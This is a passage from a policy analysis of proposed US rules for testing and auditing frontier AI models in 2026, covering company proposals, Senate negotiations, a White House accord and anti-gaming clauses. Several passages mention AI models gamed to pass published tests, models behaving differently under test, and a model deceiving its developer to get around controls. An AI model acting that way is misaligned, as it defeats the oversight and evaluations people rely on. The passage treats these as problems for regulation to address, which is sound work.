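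The outcome of a framework audit depends on what the developer promised in its framework. If it promised to hold back any model that poses a serious biological danger, the release breaks the framework. If it promised only to run the official test, the auditor can truthfully report full compliance.

In all four designs, somebody needs the power to act on credible findings that the protocol does not provide for. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, which supports the Obernolte-Trahan bill, describes a process in which a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a model that a verifier found too dangerous to release. The bill's July text relies instead on an emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce. Going to court is slower than issuing an order, but the government has to persuade a judge before it stops a product. LawAI,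 a legal research organisation, has criticised the government for acting against an AI company without due process, under powers not designed for advanced AI.

### What companies, senators and campaigners want

The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June combines several of these designs. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would write their own safety frameworks, but each would also need an independent evaluator, who would see the developer's full risk report and publish a review of it. An agency could act on any of four grounds:

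- The developer has not completed or published a required report or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixes the problem, and, in extreme cases, restrictions on models already in use. In the biology example, the evaluator's finding would meet the fourth ground even though the model had passed the official test.

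One of Anthropic's suggested safeguards against government overreach would stop the agency from acting on its own risk assessment. If government scientists found a danger that the developer's evaluator did not, the agency would have to show before acting that the evaluator was unqualified, too close to the company, or short of time or access. The choice of evaluator therefore matters a great deal. To stop companies from choosing lenient ones, Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best at random in high-stakes cases. It also wants a government agency to become capable of doing the evaluator's job itself, which would largely solve the problem.

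In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a halt to AI development but argues for slowing it down enough to keep it safe. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) summarises the proposal. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit how far AI could improve itself without human involvement and how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

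The government could block training and internal use as well as public release. This departs from product-safety law, which mostly requires testing before goods reach the market, but a model can act against outsiders during testing, as the UK AI Security Institute's agents did.

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to restrain. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) also reports an unenthusiastic reception outside Anthropic. The size thresholds in the June framework weaken Sacks's charge because they exempt small companies. But a growing company would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the leaders, a problem the Institute for Security and Technology also identified in OpenAI's proposal.

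The institute thinks companies can gain more lasting influence by helping to write the tests. If a neutral statute relies on benchmarks written by industry, industry in effect sets the rules. This is a good reason to give a public body the final say over test methods and have independent researchers check them. It is a weaker reason to have no law, because without one companies would write all the tests themselves.

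Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a bill that would combine a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that companies could challenge a block in federal court and that the bill would override state AI laws. The blocking power would address the main weakness of a duty of care, which is that courts usually act too late. The negotiators had not published a text, and by the end of September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

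Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, prefers a testing protocol that can be revised. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that under her plan, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would set standards and update them as risks changed. Government and outside testers would examine models continuously, and independent auditors would confirm compliance. Cantwell has not decided how to enforce the standards. Her plan matters more since the November elections because Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, though one professor told Stanton to expect a presidential veto.

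Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asks for binding safety standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. A framework audit alone would not meet that demand. The letter also calls for compulsory independent audits and for states to remain free to set stricter rules. Amodei agrees that states should keep that freedom. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling".

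### The September accord

The White House chose self-regulation through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent board committee oversees all three.

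The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The accord resembles a framework audit without a penalty for failing. Daihatsu and Celotex also had internal procedures, but their engineers had no reason to fear that an outsider would check.

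Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by an auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors because otherwise careless auditors will undercut careful ones. The writer has an interest in such rules, but the argument is sound, since a company that chooses its own auditor has little reason to pay extra for a stricter one.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, drew a similar lesson from other industries. Its case studies, on consumer products and energy, support using companies' expertise while checking their safety claims independently. The history of cladding panels fits this well, because Arconic knew more about its panels than anyone else and concealed the test they had failed.

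### When the evaluator runs out of time

OpenAI's June blueprint would eventually require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release. The center could recommend safeguards but not block a model. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Suppose the center can evaluate two models at once, each evaluation takes 30 days, and the deadline is also 30 days. If five companies submit models in the same week, three can release theirs without an official result. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that the rule is weakest when the evaluator is busiest, and suggests a time-limited extension instead. With 60 more days, the center could finish all five evaluations, but the last company would wait 90 days in total.

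That is a long wait in this industry. When Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. An extension is still the better default for models that could cause a catastrophe, as long as the law limits its length and gives the evaluator enough money to make extensions rare. The institute says an earlier House draft implied funding of about $100 million a year. It expects a shortage of experts to be a bigger problem than a shortage of computing power.

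The institute also questions whether the government needs a new industry of private assessors. Because there are only about five leading developers, officials could do the assessments themselves, which might be quicker to arrange and would avoid having companies pay their own examiners. The institute warns most urgently that if Congress overrides state laws before federal evaluators have working methods, neither system will protect the public in the meantime.

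### Clauses against gaming and lock-in

*Undisclosed tests* make it harder for developers to train a model to pass. The objection is that companies should have fair notice of what the law requires. One compromise is to follow Europe's road emissions test, whose rules specify the permitted driving conditions but not the exact speeds. An AI law could similarly specify the abilities it covers, the tools a tester may use and the threshold, but keep the individual tasks secret. Two secret sets of tasks might differ in difficulty, so a result close to the threshold should lead to more testing rather than an automatic ban. Secret tasks also help to detect gaming. If a model refuses 98 percent of dangerous requests on a published list but only 80 percent on a comparable secret one, its developer has probably trained it on the published list.

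A *duty to disclose design choices* would require a developer to report anything likely to change how its model behaves in a test, such as training on tasks that resemble the official ones or differences between the tested and released models. American car makers already have to disclose auxiliary emission controls. AI developers can object that their training methods are trade secrets. They could file the details confidentially, but someone would have to check what they withhold from the public. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the exceptions in OpenAI's blueprint are broad enough to cover almost anything, and recommends filing a complete version with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes. Anthropic proposes that the outside evaluator read the complete report and state publicly whether the redactions were appropriate.

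A *ban on building models to behave differently under test* would be the AI version of the ban on defeat devices. If the ban required intent, regulators would find it hard to prove, and in some cases there might be none. A ban based only on effect could prohibit harmless differences, since a good model should respond to its circumstances. The diesel cases show how long courts can argue over which differences to excuse. Legislators could punish deliberate deception and require developers to measure, report and correct unintended differences. Regulators would then need to prove intent only to punish someone.

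*Scheduled expiry* means that a protocol lapses after a set period, perhaps a year, unless the agency renews it and explains why. Officials would have to justify keeping an old test, whereas now they usually have to justify replacing it. One objection is that the rules might change while a developer is training a model. An agency that missed the date could also leave the country with no test. To prevent that, the law could still require every model to pass the expired protocol but no longer accept a pass as sufficient. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to replace the measure behind a threshold as well as change its value. They also warn, citing the early internet, that first choices about a technology can shape it for a long time.

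*Monitoring after release* may detect a problem only after it has caused harm. This is a minor drawback for faults that cause small, frequent injuries but a very serious one for a biological attack. For catastrophic risks, monitoring is therefore most useful if companies also have to report near misses. Anthropic would require a report within 15 days if, for example, a model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, unless this happened in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception.

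A reporting duty also needs to define clearly which incidents must be reported. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had no settled definition of a reportable one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and suggests that the unclear scope of the EU's reporting duty may be part of the reason. Reporting is also harder for developers that let anyone download a model, because they can't see what people do with it afterwards.

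### What passing should be worth

Lawmakers also have to decide whether a developer that passes should have any protection from lawsuits. Anthropic says that complying with a federal regime should not by itself bring immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. OpenAI's blueprint likewise rejects "blanket safe harbors". The Institute for Security and Technology replies that this leaves open whether compliance would count as evidence of reasonable care, which a court would have to decide.

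The usual objection is that companies have less reason to take part in testing if it gives them no legal protection. This matters for a voluntary scheme such as the September accord, because a thorough evaluation can produce documents that later help someone sue. It matters much less if the law requires evaluation. Even then, a narrow defence for dangers that the developer disclosed and the regulator expressly accepted could encourage openness. In the biology example, passing the written test would not by itself protect the developer from a claim about the laboratory coaching.

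Bommasani and colleagues use "safe harbor" for a different protection, one that covers a model's outside evaluators rather than its developer. An independent researcher might have to break a developer's terms of use to discover that its model can help a beginner do laboratory work, a capability the official test had missed. Without such protection, the researcher could lose access to the model or be sued for that research.
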